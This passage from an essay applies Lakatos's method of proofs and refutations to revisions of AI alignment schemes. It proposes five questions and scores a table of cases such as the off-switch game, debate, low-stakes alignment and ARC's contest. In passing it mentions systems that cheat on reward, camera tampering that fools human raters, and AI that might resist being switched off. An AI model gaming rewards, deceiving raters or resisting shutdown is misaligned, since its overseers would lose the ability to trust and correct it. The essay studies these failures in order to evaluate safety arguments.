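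Two cases from nineteenth-century mathematics may also be limited evidence. *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* observes that refutations are rare in mathematics and were almost non-existent in the twentieth century, and that critics often call the story of Euler's formula a singular case. It also regards the standards for research programmes as blunt instruments for understanding mathematics, because they have to apply equally to Newton and Freud. Corfield doubts that any simple set of techniques will account for what mathematicians do. The rarity of refutations matters less here, because people refute alignment schemes all the time. But the other doubts are good reasons to treat Lakatos's standards as questions to ask about a case, not as a way to calculate a score.

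### Five questions for a revised scheme

Suppose somebody has changed an alignment scheme, or the claim about it, in response to a failure story. Lakatos's standards suggest four questions about the change, and the fact that people will use the scheme suggests another:

1. *Is there a reason for the exclusion that doesn't depend on saving the scheme?* Christiano had one for rejecting his story about an AI that simulates every atom, and Delta had none for rejecting the picture-frame.
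2. *Did the change come from the step that failed?* Someone should be able to point to the lemma that the failure story refutes and explain how the change deals with it.
3. *Does it predict or prevent failures that nobody had raised?* One way to find out is to give the new version to a breaker who had no part in the repair. ARC did this with the winning proposals in its contest.
4. *Can developers check the condition in a deployed system?* Lakatos didn't need this question for theorems about polyhedra.
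5. *How much of the original aim survives?* Zeta thinks that one should always be ready to exchange a problem for a better one. This is good advice in mathematics, but people who build powerful AI systems will still have the original problem.

Here is how the earlier cases do:

| Change | Independent reason? | From the failed step? | New failures? | Checkable? | What is left of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
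| Using "tool" to mean an AI without harmful goals | No | No | No | No | Little, if people want agents |
| Bengio's honest Predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions hold | Not yet | Most of it |
| Turner's account of reward | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly, by experiment | All of it, but systems still cheat |
| The stepwise baseline for side effects | Yes | Yes | Some, but not the car | Yes, if doing nothing is clearly safe | Most of it |
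| Low-stakes alignment | Yes | Yes | Only if people notice them | Partly | Work that people can undo |
| The off-switch game with all its conditions | Yes | Yes | Some | Only some conditions | A single decision |
| Debate limited to stable arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes, in theory | Yes, for each argument, in the newest protocol | Unknown |
| Consistent answers in ARC's contest | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Most of it |
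| Retraining by automated researchers | Yes | Often unclear | Yes, on unseen tests of the same failure | Yes, if a benchmark exists | Failures that people can measure |

The researchers don't use these questions, and some of the entries are debatable. For example, Turner wasn't repairing his own scheme, so "the failed step" in his entry is a step in someone else's account of a failure.

It would be a mistake to count the yeses. The conditions in the off-switch game do well on the first two questions, but developers can't check all of the conditions, so they can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular system is safe. The automated researchers are nearly the opposite case. They often found what worked by trial and error, and perhaps nobody knows which step in an argument they repaired, but the result is measurable. The first three questions are the most useful for deciding what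 to work on next. For a decision about release, a "no" to the fourth should usually be reason enough not to rely on the scheme.

In the fifth and sixth steps of Lakatos's list, mathematicians who have found a guilty lemma check where else they have relied on it. In alignment, one such lemma is that people can recognise a bad outcome when they see it. Low-stakes alignment, the off-switch game, Christiano's simplest scheme and tools whose users approve each plan all need it. Debate is an improvement because it needs the lemma only for small steps. A failure story about this lemma is therefore evidence against several schemes, even if its author had only one in mind.

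### When each response is progress

*Surrender* is progress when a critic has shown that the fault lies in an essential part of the scheme, and the person who abandons the scheme records which step failed. It becomes evasion if the replacement depends on the same step. For example, a developer might give up human ratings because of camera tampering and then build a tool that asks a person to approve every plan.

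*Monster-barring* is easier to defend than the class first thought. Delta's claim that a polyhedron is a surface looked like a trick to exclude the nested cubes, but Cauchy's proof works on surfaces. As the theory of surfaces replaced the theory of solids, mathematicians had good reason to adopt Delta's definition unchanged, because it was now useful in a proof.

In alignment, redefining a term is reasonable if people can apply the new definition without first finding out whether the system misbehaved, and if the argument for safety uses it. Somebody must also deal with the cases the definition excludes. Bengio's guarantees, for instance, don't cover people who use the Predictor to build an agent. This exclusion is fair in a claim about training, as long as nobody treats the danger as solved.

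*Monster-adjustment* is progress when the new description leads to different predictions, and when its supporters also apply it to cases they find convenient. Lakatos gives a good example of evasion in Hoppe, who claimed that his general formula covered everything. When two tetrahedra joined at an edge didn't fit, Hoppe said to count the shared edge and vertices twice. Counting this way is fine in itself, but no counterexample can refute the formula if one may recount whenever it fails.

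*Exception-barring* is progress when the restricted domain is useful, people can tell whether they are inside it, and they keep to it. Beta eventually decides that it is a matter of temperament whether one approaches the truth "through ever false overstatements or through ever true understatements". He may be right about mathematics. But a developer who releases an AI system because of an overstated claim can hurt people before anyone refutes it, so it is better to begin with the understatement. Exception-barring becomes evasion when the developer adds exceptions after every accident but remains just as confident about everything else. It is also evasion when a company tests a system on reversible office work and sells it for running a power station.

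Lakatos ranks *lemma-incorporation* highest, but people can misuse it too. After the cylinder appears, Alpha retreats to the irrefutable theorem that the formula holds for all polyhedra on which one can perform Cauchy's thought-experiment. Kappa mocks a similar move when he asks why Gamma doesn't define "stretching" as any change that leaves V, E and F the same. The alignment version would be "this system is safe if training gave it the goals we intended". Such a condition openly identifies the step that failed, but it does little more than restate the conclusion. It becomes useful only when someone finds an independent way to check whether it holds.

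Even a precise condition can be evasive if people quote the theorem without it, or if the theorem has so many conditions that hardly any real system meets them. An AI that meets every condition in the off-switch argument has correct beliefs about people, and its operator knows everything relevant that the AI knows and rarely makes a mistake. The AI would let her switch it off, but she would seldom have any reason to. The systems that most need an off switch are the ones that don't meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't cover them.
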